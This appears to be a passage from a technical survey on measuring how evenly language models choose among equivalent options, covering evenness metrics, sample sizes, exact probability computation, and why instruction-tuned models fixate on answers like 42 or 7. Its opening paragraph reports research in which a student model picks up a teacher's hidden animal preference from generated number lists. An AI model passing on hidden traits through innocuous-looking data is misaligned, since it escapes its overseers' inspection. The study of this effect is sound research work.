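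Trained students do depend on context this strongly, at least when they answer questions about animals. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf". The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, so a test that used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

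If a model gave every number the same probability in every context, its lists could not pass a preference on to a student, but the model could still have one. Nief and colleagues note that a high enough temperature makes a teacher's numbers nearly uniform and stops the transfer. Raising the temperature doesn't change the model itself, so the teacher has the same preference for owls as before.

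## How is evenness measured across many samples?

To measure how evenly a model chooses, an evaluator has to repeat the same request, because pooling different requests can hide a preference for some answers. The evaluator then counts how often the model gives each valid answer or, if the model's parameters are public, computes each answer's probability directly. A score summarizes these counts or probabilities as a single number, and different scores are sensitive to different kinds of unevenness.

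### What each score detects

TV measures how much probability is misplaced, but not whether the excess is on one answer or many. For example, three hypothetical models that pick integers from 1 to 100 could all have a TV of 0.20. The first returns 42 in 21% of its answers and the other integers equally often. The second returns each odd integer 1.4% of the time and each even integer 0.6% of the time. The third never returns twenty of the integers and returns the other eighty equally often.

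| Model | TV | Entropy deficit | KL divergence from uniform | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours 42 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.050 |
| Favours odd integers | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| Omits twenty integers | 0.20 | 0.22 | infinite | 0.013 |
| Perfectly even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. For N possible answers, its maximum is log N, reached when the distribution is uniform. The entropy deficit is how far the entropy falls below that maximum. Because the deficit weights each answer by the model's probability of giving it, it is much more sensitive to one answer the model gives far too often than to answers it rarely gives.

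Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can weight the answers by the uniform probabilities instead:

KL = Σ (1/N) · log((1/N)/pᵢ)

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses this direction, with the target distribution first. Of these measures, this score is the most sensitive to neglected answers, and a single answer with zero probability makes it infinite. This makes it awkward to use with counts, because after 100 draws from a perfect source, about 37 of the 100 integers have not yet appeared and the score is infinite.

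Some tasks have no complete list of valid answers. For random first names, Zhang and colleagues report the entropy of 1,000 samples and their coverage, which is the number of different answers among them. Coverage can be high even when the answers are uneven. A model that picks 7 in 91% of its answers and each other integer from 1 to 10 in 1% will almost certainly cover all ten in 1,000 samples, although its TV is 0.81.

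The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the misplaced probability would have to move along the number line. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) uses this distance because most of its tasks involve continuous quantities. The measure is poorly suited to the integer task. A model that returns only odd integers from 1 to 100 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, against 25 for a model that always answers 50, because each missing even integer is one step from an odd one. The odd-only model's TV is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, which reflects the problem much better.

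The collision probability is the chance that two separate answers match. It equals Σ pᵢ² and reaches its minimum of 1/N only when the distribution is uniform. An examiner can estimate it by counting matching pairs of answers.

The chi-square test adds up (count − expected count)² / expected count over all the answers. When the target is uniform, this is the collision count in another form. With s matching pairs among n answers, the statistic is

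χ² = 2Ns/n + N − n

For a perfectly even source over 100 integers, the statistic is about 99 and exceeds 135 only 1% of the time. The test converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability that such a source would produce counts at least as uneven as those observed.

A p-value depends on both the size of a tilt and the number of answers. If a model returns each odd integer 1.02% of the time and each even integer 0.98%, the TV is 0.01. With 10,000 answers, the expected statistic rises only from 99 to 103, and the test usually won't reject evenness. With a million answers, it rises to about 499, and the test rejects evenness overwhelmingly. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for some models asked for a random digit. Such a value rules out an even spread but doesn't show how uneven the spread is.

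Chi-square can also miss a small tilt towards a single answer. If 42 has a probability of 1.5% and the other integers share the rest equally, 42 comes up about 150 times in 10,000 answers instead of 100. A chi-square test at the 1% level would detect this only about a quarter of the time, because random variation in the other 99 counts hides the difference. A test that rejects evenness when the largest count reaches 140 would detect it about 80% of the time. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (2021) studies tilts confined to a few answers and finds that a test of this kind can reach the theoretical limit for detecting them. The largest-count test is a sensible addition to chi-square when looking for a model's favourite number.

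### How much unevenness does chance produce?

Samples from a perfectly even source usually have slightly uneven counts, so the total variation distance (TV) computed from them tends to be above zero even when the true value is zero. The size of this bias can be calculated from how much each count varies.

1. Each integer's count has an average of n/N and a standard deviation of about √(n/N).
2. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π) times the standard deviation.
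3. TV is half the sum of N such distances, each divided by n, which gives

expected TV ≈ (N/2n) · √(2/π) · √(n/N) = √(N/(2πn))

| Draws from a perfect source over 100 integers | Exact expected TV | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The approximation is rough when n is close to N, because counts that average about 1 don't follow a bell curve. It fails when n is smaller than N. For 10 draws, it gives an impossible value of 1.26, while the true value is at least 0.90.

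The bias is large at the sample sizes researchers have used. Ansari notes that earlier studies of random numbers typically made about 100 calls per setting. With that many calls, a flawless generator would score 0.37 on the range from 1 to 100. Subtracting 0.37 from a model's score does not properly correct for the bias, because the bias shrinks as the model becomes more uneven. For example, a model that always answers 42 scores exactly 0.99 however many times it is asked.

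It is safer to draw the same number of answers from a real random number generator and compare the two scores. Ansari checked the measuring code this way, with 200,000 draws from each of two generators, and got TVs of 0.0040 and 0.0087. Noise alone accounts for scores of this size, since the formula gives about 0.004 for a range of 20 integers and 0.009 for 100.

### How many answers does a test need?

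Statisticians have studied a version of this problem called uniformity testing. The task is to decide from samples whether a source is uniform or at least ε from uniform in total variation (TV) distance. This takes far fewer samples than estimating how the source differs from uniform.

The collision test counts matching pairs of answers. Among n answers there are about n²/2 pairs, and about n²/(2N) of them match if the source is uniform over N options. This count typically varies by about its square root, n/√(2N). A source with a total variation distance (TV) of ε from uniform has a collision probability of at least (1 + 4ε²)/N, which adds at least 2ε²n²/N matching pairs. Because the extra matches grow with n² and the noise only with n, the test can detect the unevenness once n is on the order of √N/ε².

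Goldreich and Ron proposed this test in 2000, but their analysis required √N/ε⁴ samples. In 2008 Paninski proved that every test needs at least on the order of √N/ε² samples. He also gave a test that reaches this limit when ε is not too small. *As Easy as ABC* (2021) describes that test's statistic as the number of answers seen exactly once. In 2016 Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues proved in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that the original collision test also reaches the limit.

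Learning the whole distribution to within a TV of ε takes on the order of N/ε² samples, which *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives as sufficient. Setting the bias formula, √(N/(2πn)), equal to ε gives the same scaling, n = N/(2πε²).

| Task, with ε = 0.1 | Valid answers | √N/ε² (to test) | N/ε² (to learn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random integer | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
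| Order of five words | 120 | about 1,100 | 12,000 |
| Order of ten words | 3,628,800 | about 190,000 | about 363 million |

These figures show how the number of samples needed grows and are not exact requirements. The theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees a correct verdict at least 75% of the time with 3,200·√N/ε² samples, where ε is twice the TV. For a TV of 0.1 over 100 integers, that is 800,000 samples, which is far more than necessary. An ordinary chi-square test with 2,000 samples would detect unevenness of this size more than 95% of the time, even in the hardest case, where half the integers are slightly too common and half slightly too rare.

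Measuring how uneven a model's choices are takes many more samples than detecting that they are uneven. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (2017) cites a result by Valiant and Valiant that, for N possible outcomes and on the order of N/ln N samples, the worst-case error in estimating the distance from uniform stays constant as N grows. For orderings of ten words, N/ln N is about 240,000. An examiner could therefore show that a model's word orders are uneven but be unable to tell whether the total variation distance is 0.2 or 0.5.

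### Checking the order of ten words

In the word-order task, evenness is no harder to measure for five words than for integers, since 10,000 answers would include each of the 120 orders about 83 times. With ten words, at least 99.7% of the possible orders would not appear in 10,000 answers, so the TV computed from the counts would be at least 0.997 even for a model that chose perfectly evenly.

A tester can still check simpler consequences of a uniform spread. Each word should appear in each of the ten positions 10% of the time. For each of the 45 pairs of words, each word should come before the other half the time. Among 10,000 answers, there are about 50 million pairs of answers, and about 14 of those pairs should match exactly.

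None of these checks is enough alone. The table shows what each would find in 10,000 answers from five imaginary models.

| Behaviour of the model | True TV | Positions | Pairs of words | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one order or its reverse, half the time each | almost 1 | caught | missed | caught |
| Gives the ten rotations of one order equally often | almost 1 | missed | caught | caught |
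| Gives the ten rotations and their reverses equally often | almost 1 | missed | missed | caught |
| Puts one word first 20% of the time, otherwise random | 0.1 | caught | caught | missed |
| Gives only orders an even number of swaps from alphabetical | 0.5 | missed | missed | usually caught |

A rotation moves words from the front of the list to the back, keeping them in the same order. The model that uses rotations and reverses produces only 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders, yet every position and every pair is perfectly balanced. Two of its answers match 5% of the time, so the problem shows up in the collision count almost immediately. Counting collisions is a poor way to detect mild biases, though. The model that puts a favourite word first twice as often as it should would produce about 15 matching pairs instead of 14, while the position check would show the word in first place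 2,000 times instead of 1,000.

The last model gives only half of the possible orders. It produces about 28 matches in 10,000 answers, which is usually enough to distinguish it from a perfect model, which produces about 14. In 1,000 answers, both models would usually produce no matches, and all three checks would miss the flaw.

Position is probably the best place to start looking for leftover preferences, because a preference for one word could move it towards the front. A tendency to put one particular word directly after another needs a separate check, which the tester has to think of in advance.

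### Computing the probabilities exactly

Ansari avoids sampling noise by computing the model's probability for every valid integer. This requires an open-weight model, one with public parameters. The probability of an integer is

P(integer) = Σ over its spellings [product of the token probabilities × probability of stopping]

The stopping term is necessary because the text "1" is also the beginning of "17". Suppose a model writes one digit per token and starts its answer with 1 in 20% of cases. If it stops there in 30% of those cases, the answer 1 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If it follows the 1 with a 7 in 10% of cases and then stops in 90% of those, the answer 17 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8%. Without the stopping term, the answer 1 would get a probability of 20%, which includes the probability of 17. Zhang and colleagues deal with the same problem by attaching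 an end marker to every answer.

Summing over spellings matters because a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually treats "17" with and without a leading space as different tokens. Ansari scores both forms. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, add up the probabilities of four forms of each colour word, capitalised or not and with or without a leading space.

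The valid mass is the total probability of all the valid integers, or the chance that the model gives a usable answer. Ansari divides each probability by the valid mass before computing TV. One base model, Mistral-7B, would have been the most even in the study, with a TV of 0.061, but its valid mass was only 0.027, so the score described less than 3% of what the model would write. Ansari excludes results with a valid mass below 0.10. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the comparison becomes meaningful above about 0.75.

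The calculation takes little compute for integers. A range of 100 needs at most 200 short runs of the model, and Ansari calculates the results for 29 sampling settings from the same runs. Ten words would need at least 3.6 million runs, so sampling remains the practical choice for them.

Ansari checked the method against 5,000 sampled answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a small instruction-tuned model, on the range from 1 to 30 at a temperature of 0.7.

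| | Computed | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Valid mass | 0.150 | 0.144 |
| Probability of the likeliest integer, 15 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| TV from uniform | 0.708 | 0.728 |

Ansari attributes the gap in TV to the upward bias of small samples. But only about 721 of the 5,000 answers were valid integers, and random variation in a sample that small could explain the gap without any bias. The agreement is good, but it was checked for only one model under one condition, so a mistake specific to another model's tokeniser could be missed.

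The method also leaves out some of the probability, because a model can write "1" and then "7" even when its tokeniser has a single token for "17". Ansari does not score such spellings and did not measure how much probability they carry. Ansari also counts a line break as stopping, so a chatbot that would write an integer and then continue on the next line is treated as having answered with the integer alone.

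Closed models are harder to measure because their developers do not release the full probabilities, so sampling is usually the only option for the most capable commercial systems. Every model in Ansari's study has 8 billion parameters or fewer.

A further difficulty is that many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B opens a block of reasoning with a probability of 0.99965, and the probability that it immediately gives a valid integer is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ansari therefore switches the reasoning off, so the results may not apply to the way people normally use the model. Gu and colleagues point out that reading the probabilities after the reasoning doesn't help, because the model may have already settled on a number. If the reasoning ends with a decision to say 42, that answer will have a probability near 100% even if the model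 reaches a different number on each run. The relevant probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might write, and estimating that average means going back to sampling.

### Separate requests or one list

A model can be asked for 1,000 integers in a single list or for one integer in each of 1,000 separate requests. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models both ways on fifteen distributions, and counted a model as passing on a distribution when the p-value was above 0.01. With lists, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. With separate requests, ten of the eleven models passed on none. GPT-4o passed on 40% with lists and none with separate requests. When it was asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, its Wasserstein distance from that distribution (lower is closer) was 0.02 for the list and 0.16 for separate requests.

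A list can look more even because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can compensate for them. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, produced lists of digits that repeated every ten values. The counts in such a list are nearly equal, but the rest of the list is predictable from the first ten digits. The list would easily pass the usual chi-square test, which only detects counts that are too uneven. For 1,024 digits, a repeating list gives a statistic of about 0.02, while random digits give about 9 on average. Testers should therefore also treat a suspiciously low value as a failure.

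Gu and colleagues also measured autocorrelation, which is how strongly each value predicts the value a fixed number of places later. When they requested one digit at a time and showed Gemini-2.5-Pro all its previous answers, the counts were reasonably even, but the model tended to avoid digits close to its last one. When they showed it only its last answer, it tended to alternate between low digits and 7.

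Long lists also have practical problems. Models often return the wrong number of values. When Zhao and colleagues tested two models, the fit to the target worsened once lists grew past about 1,000 values.

Separate requests are the better test for leftover preferences because the model cannot correct its first inclination. An examiner who already has many lists can approximate this test by looking only at the first value in each. Gu and colleagues found that first values did not follow the target distribution, even though whole lists sometimes did.

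### Wording and sampling settings

The order of the options in a request can change which ones the model favours. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", and the model favoured "up". When they listed "up" and "down" first, it favoured "left" and "right". Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second, even when the text implied different odds.

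To separate a habit of picking the first option from a preference for a particular outcome, an examiner can put the options in every possible order, or in many random orders, and average the results. If a model always picks the first option, its averaged results have a TV of 0, although its TV for any single order is as high as possible. A model that likes owls will still pick owls too often after averaging. The examiner should report the TV for single orders as well as for the averaged results, because the average alone would hide the position habit.

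Temperature can create unevenness as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a model chooses each integer from 0 to 19 with equal probability at temperature 1 and writes one digit per token. Eleven of the twenty integers begin with 1, so the first token has a 55% chance of being 1 and a 5% chance of being each other digit. At temperature 0.5, the probability of starting with 1 rises to 93%, and the TV rises from 0 to 0.38.

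Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Gu and colleagues used the recommended settings for Qwen3, which include a k of 20. If each of 100 integers were a single token, a perfectly even model could choose only 20 of them under this setting, giving a TV of 0.8. The effect is usually much smaller in practice. Ansari found that top-p sampling at temperature 1 and a p of 0.95 raised the TV by a median of 0.035 and never by more than 0.082.

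The computer's number format can also affect the result. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. Across 3,715 comparisons, the median TV between the two sets of probabilities was 0.017, and the most likely integer was the same in 96% of them. At low temperatures, the two sets rarely differed but could differ completely, because when two integers are almost tied as the most likely, a rounding difference determines which one the model nearly always gives.

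### Missing answers and repeated tests

Models sometimes refuse, add a sentence before the number or return something outside the range. Discarding these answers distorts the measured distribution unless they are equally likely to replace any integer. Very high temperatures make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues tried to flatten the distribution with temperatures up to 10, but the models often failed to put the number in the requested format. The remaining answers may then look more even while representing a smaller share of the model's output. Every score should be reported with the share of valid answers, as Ansari's tables do with the valid mass.

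Running many tests produces false alarms. At the 1% level, a perfectly even model that faces 100 independent tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least one. Counting a task as failed only when its p-value is below 0.01/100 lowers the overall risk to about 1%. False alarms cannot explain the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. The models failed 164 of the 165 tests with separate requests, while perfect samplers would have failed only one or two.

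The same problem arises within a single task when the examiner looks at the counts before deciding which integer to test. If a source chooses randomly and evenly among 100 integers, the most frequent integer in 10,000 answers typically appears about 125 times, which would look like a clear preference if considered alone. The examiner can avoid this error by using half the answers to find the most frequent integer and the other half to test whether it still comes up too often.

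## How evenly do current models choose?

Instruction-tuned models choose much less evenly than their base models, and some give the same answer almost every time. Ansari computed exact probabilities for small open-weight models asked for a random integer from 1 to 30. In all fifteen pairs where both the base model and its tuned version gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from uniform. Five of the pairs show the range:

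| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Likeliest integer, base | Likeliest integer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The highest possible TV for this range is 0.967, so the tuned gemma-3-4b is about as uneven as a model can be. It gives 17 with a probability of 99.96%. The base version of OLMo-2-7B is nearly even. Its most likely integer has a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly even choice. The fifteen pairs are not independent evidence, since they come from five developers and eight are from the Qwen family.

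Ansari also prompted the two kinds of model differently, giving the base models two worked examples to continue and the tuned models a chat request with the reply already started as "Answer: ". Some of the gap could come from this difference in format.

### Turning the tuning up and down

A second group removed that doubt by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model's parameters. Jang, Kim and Lee, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, took a base model with parameters θ_base and its tuned version with parameters θ_tuned, and tested models with the parameters

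θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

An α of 0 gives the base model and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. An α of 1.25 moves every parameter a quarter further than tuning did, in the same direction. The researchers asked for answers with stated odds on five tasks: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin and three uneven targets. They drew 200 answers per task and averaged the TV from the stated odds.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
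|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is strong evidence that the instruction tuning itself causes the unevenness. Additional training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same Qwen base on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data, had an average TV of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540 in its normal chat format.

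These averages include uneven targets, which matter less here, but the two even tasks show the same pattern. Tuning raised the TV of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.11 to 0.45 when choosing a number from 1 to 5, and from 0.05 to 0.41 when flipping a coin. With 200 answers, chance would produce a TV of about 0.06 and 0.03 respectively, even if the model chose perfectly evenly.

The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after each training stage, so Jang and colleagues could see when the unevenness appeared. The average TV was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It rose to 0.411 after DPO and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The stages were in the same order in a second run.

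About 40% of the total rise therefore came before the model had trained on any pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions supervised tuning but no RLHF, also rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Forced choices between equally good answers, which *Calibrating indifference* treats as the main cause, may contribute at the DPO stage but cannot explain the rise at the supervised stage. Each stage also builds on the one before, so the OLMo-2 figures don't show how much DPO would have added alone.

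West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern when they compared four ways of tuning the same base model, Llama-3.1. They asked each version for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. All four tuned versions returned 7 far too often, and their chi-square scores were roughly ten times the base model's or higher. The version with only supervised tuning was the least uneven of the four. The 70-billion-parameter versions, including the base model, chose less evenly than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

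The models also chose unevenly in a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could compute the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A player who chooses each place with equal probability wins 86% of the rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, and Meta's tuned version won 31.0%.

Newer open models behave similarly. Gu and colleagues measured the probability that two versions of OLMo-3-7B gave each digit when asked for a random one. The tuned version, with its reasoning switched off, gave 3 a probability of 69% (TV 0.65), while the base model gave no digit more than 14% (TV 0.11).

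### Favourite numbers and human habits

People also favour certain numbers. The psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints 0 and 1, the midpoint 5, even numbers and multiples of 3, leaving only 7.

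Ansari tested whether models follow the same rules. For integers from 1 to 100, the typical results were as follows, where 1 means no tilt:

| Comparison | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The integer 1, relative to those between the endpoints | 0.36 | almost 0 |
| The integer 100, relative to those between the endpoints | 0.41 | almost 0 |
| Multiples of 10, relative to an even spread | 0.92 | 0.00 |
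| Other multiples of 5, relative to an even spread | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd integers, relative to even ones | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The comparison of odd and even integers excludes multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's most frequent choice. Otherwise, a model that chose one odd number such as 73 very often would appear to favour odd numbers in general.

Base models already avoid the endpoints, and tuned models almost never return them. This fits the account of how people choose, as does the preference for odd numbers, although most tuned models show that preference clearly only on the largest range. Models avoid round numbers only after tuning, and this is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's explanation. They show almost no avoidance of the midpoint. On the range from 1 to 5, tuned models favoured 3, the exact midpoint, in 30 of 33 tests.

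The only model favourite that matches the human data is 7, which was the most likely integer from 1 to 10 in 28 of the 33 tests. On the range from 1 to 100, the most likely integer was 42 in 13 tests and 73 in six, and no other integer led in more than two. On the range from 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten of the fifteen pairs and fell in five, so tuning didn't push every model towards the same number.

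Tuned models are also far more predictable than a crowd of people. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, people choose 7 about 28% of the time, which gives the crowd a TV of at least 0.18. On the same range, the typical base model has a TV of 0.19 and the typical tuned model 0.74. A model that had only learned to imitate the crowd would return 7 about as often as people do, but GPT-4o returned it in 97% of the 200 answers that Jang and colleagues collected.

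Models also show human habits when they write several numbers in a row. People tend to avoid repeats because repeats don't look random. When West and Potts asked for ten integers from 0 to 10, every tuned model most often gave a list with no repeats. A truly random source would produce such a list only 0.15% of the time. The base models' lists usually contained three repeats, as truly random lists do.

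### Commercial models

GPT-4o favours particular answers in other formats too. It picked heads in 85% of coin flips and G in 47% of requests for a random letter. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it never did, and it picked 37 in 52% of its answers. They also asked five other tuned models for 200 random integers from 1 to 100, one per request.

| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different integers returned |
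|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| Perfectly even source | none | about 3% for the most frequent | about 87 |

GPT-5.4 chooses much more evenly than GPT-4o, though its choices are still clearly uneven. Ansari's small tuned models almost never return an endpoint, but DeepSeek's most frequent choice is one, so not all tuned models avoid endpoints.

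In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested seven more models on 100 written requests for a random choice between equivalent options. They made each request 50 times with reasoning switched off and divided the entropy of the answers by its maximum, so 1 means the answers were perfectly even and 0 means they were all the same. A source that chose evenly at random among four options would score about 0.98 over 50 answers. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.49, GPT-5.1 0.60 and Doubao Seed 1.6 0.61. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2.5 scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In Chinese, Kimi's score fell to 0.18.

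Three Gemini models chose unevenly even when the request explained why evenness mattered. Gu and colleagues told them to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. They repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who always targets the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against an even patrol. The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each almost never inspected one of the servers.

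In the study by Zhao and colleagues, eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, failed nearly all of their tests with separate requests. Strong performance on other tasks evidently does not make a model choose evenly.

### Choices between words

Numbers are an unusual case because the prompt doesn't list the options. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, audited how 42 models choose between two words. The test uses 30 pairs of ordinary words, such as sweet and bitter, although the summary calls them meaningless labels. Alonso describes the task as a forced choice with no correct answer, not as a request to choose at random. A model that always says "sweet" has therefore not disobeyed an instruction, and many people might answer the same way.

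The audit can still separate a preference for a word from a habit of picking the first option, because each pair appeared in both orders. Each model answered ten times in each order, both with and without an extra sentence of context. Of the 50,400 planned answers, 48,316 were usable. Without the extra sentence, the models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% in the reverse order. The average of 67.5% shows a clear habit of picking the first option.

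Even with the two orders combined, sweet was chosen over bitter 90.6% of the time, and quiet over loud 87.1% of the time. The more common word was chosen more often in only 19 of the 30 pairs, so word frequency explains little of the imbalance.

The direction of these figures is more reliable than their size. Alonso used a temperature of 0.7, which raises a 70% preference to 77%. The percentages also combine results from 42 models. The service that ran the models sent requests for the same open model to different providers, whose results differed by up to 8 percentage points. One person did the audit independently, with AI assistance.

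*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a related result for choices between social groups, such as male and female. Models that claimed to have answered at random mostly picked the same group after the options swapped places, and explicitly asking for a random answer did not fix this.

A tiny difference between the options can also decide the answer. Lovering and colleagues described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and had GPT-4o name the colour of a marble drawn blindly. The model gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure is just over 50%. A trainer who wants to reward evenness would have to make sure that the options are equal, because even a slight advantage may lead a tuned model to choose one option every time.

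### Can a better prompt even out the answers?

The failures occur even though the model understands the request. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities for their five tasks and had a separate program draw from them, the average TV was 0.03. When GPT-4o had to give one answer per request, the average ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across eight prompts. These included a plain request, a warning about the model's own bias, and 20 sample answers in the right proportions.

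The gap is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the target odds, so GPT-4o only had to repeat them. Writing a list of 20 answers also gave a TV of 0.03, but the ten lists for each task were in nearly the same order. GPT-4o was reproducing the right proportions rather than making 20 random choices. When the list had only one answer, it failed as badly as before.

One of the eight prompts told GPT-4o to draw a number between 0 and 1 and look up the corresponding answer. The numbers it wrote were too close together, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.19, where an even spread would give 0.29. On the choice from 1 to 5, it gave the answer that corresponded to its number only 37.5% of the time.

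Supplying a random number in the prompt works much better. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt, and Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted these into digits whose counts passed a chi-square test. Access to a programming tool did not reliably help. The Gemini models wrote code to pick a random number but did not set a seed, the starting value that determines a generator's output. The tool kept returning the same result, possibly because it started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro but not always for Gemini 2.5.

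String Seed of Thought is a prompting method designed to work without outside randomness. The model first writes a random-looking string, then derives its answer from the string by a fixed calculation, such as adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of several models and found that every model used some characters too often. It concludes that any method that directly uses such strings as random seeds inherits the bias.

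How much bias remains depends on the calculation. Suppose each character has an odd code 60% of the time, independently of the others. Answers based on one character would split 60 to 40, but the sum of all 16 codes would be odd almost exactly 50% of the time. But the sum doesn't help if the model keeps writing the same few strings, and Gu and colleagues found that models asked to invent their own seeds produced certain ones repeatedly.

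In 2025, Xiao and colleagues proposed verbalised rejection sampling to reduce bias in coin flips. A program, rather than the model, proposes an outcome, and the model decides whether to accept it given the desired odds. This repeats until the model accepts one. If the program proposes each integer equally often and the desired odds are also equal, the model should accept every proposal, so all the randomness comes from the program.

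These methods are useful to someone who needs a fair choice, but they leave the model's own tilt in place.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The answers are so concentrated mainly because of instruction tuning. Imitation of people can't explain the concentration, because a human crowd is about as uneven as a base model. The order of the options can't explain it either, because a request for an integer from 1 to 100 doesn't list any. The experiments are less clear about why a model picks 17 or 42 in particular.

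Tuning often changes which integer a model favours. In Ansari's fifteen pairs of base and tuned models on the range from 1 to 30, the base model's likeliest integer stayed the likeliest in only three. A lower temperature would exaggerate the base model's preferences but generally leave the same integer likeliest. The base version of gemma-3-4b chose 17 slightly less often than an even choice would, yet the tuned version almost always chooses it. The different prompts may account for some of these changes, and a base model's favourite means little when its choices are nearly even.

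Wording affects which number at least some models favour. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B picks 12 81% of the time in an ordinary chat, but picks 15 99% of the time when its reply is made to start with "Answer: ". The larger Qwen3 models and the tuned gemma-3 models kept the same favourite in both formats.

Jang and colleagues measured a similar effect on open questions, such as which city a person lives in. They asked four models five such questions, either in one fixed wording or in ten paraphrases. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98, equivalent to 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01. A favourite that disappears when the question is rephrased is weak evidence of a leftover preference. A word the model favours in both orders, such as "sweet", is stronger evidence, although it may reflect an ordinary human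 taste.

Human habits probably contribute as well. Base models learn from human text and already avoid endpoints, which suggests that this habit comes from the text. Ansari hypothesizes that the tuning examples carry more such habits, but considers this untestable for the models in the study because their tuning data are not public. However, one of those models was OLMo-2, and Jang and colleagues note that its developers released its full training pipeline. Someone could therefore search its tuning examples for arbitrary choices of numbers and check whether multiples of 10 are already rare among them.

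## Can supervised training make a model choose evenly?

Supplying randomness in a prompt leaves a model's own probabilities as uneven as before. Supervised training can change them, provided the trainer knows how likely each valid answer should be.

### Training towards a known distribution

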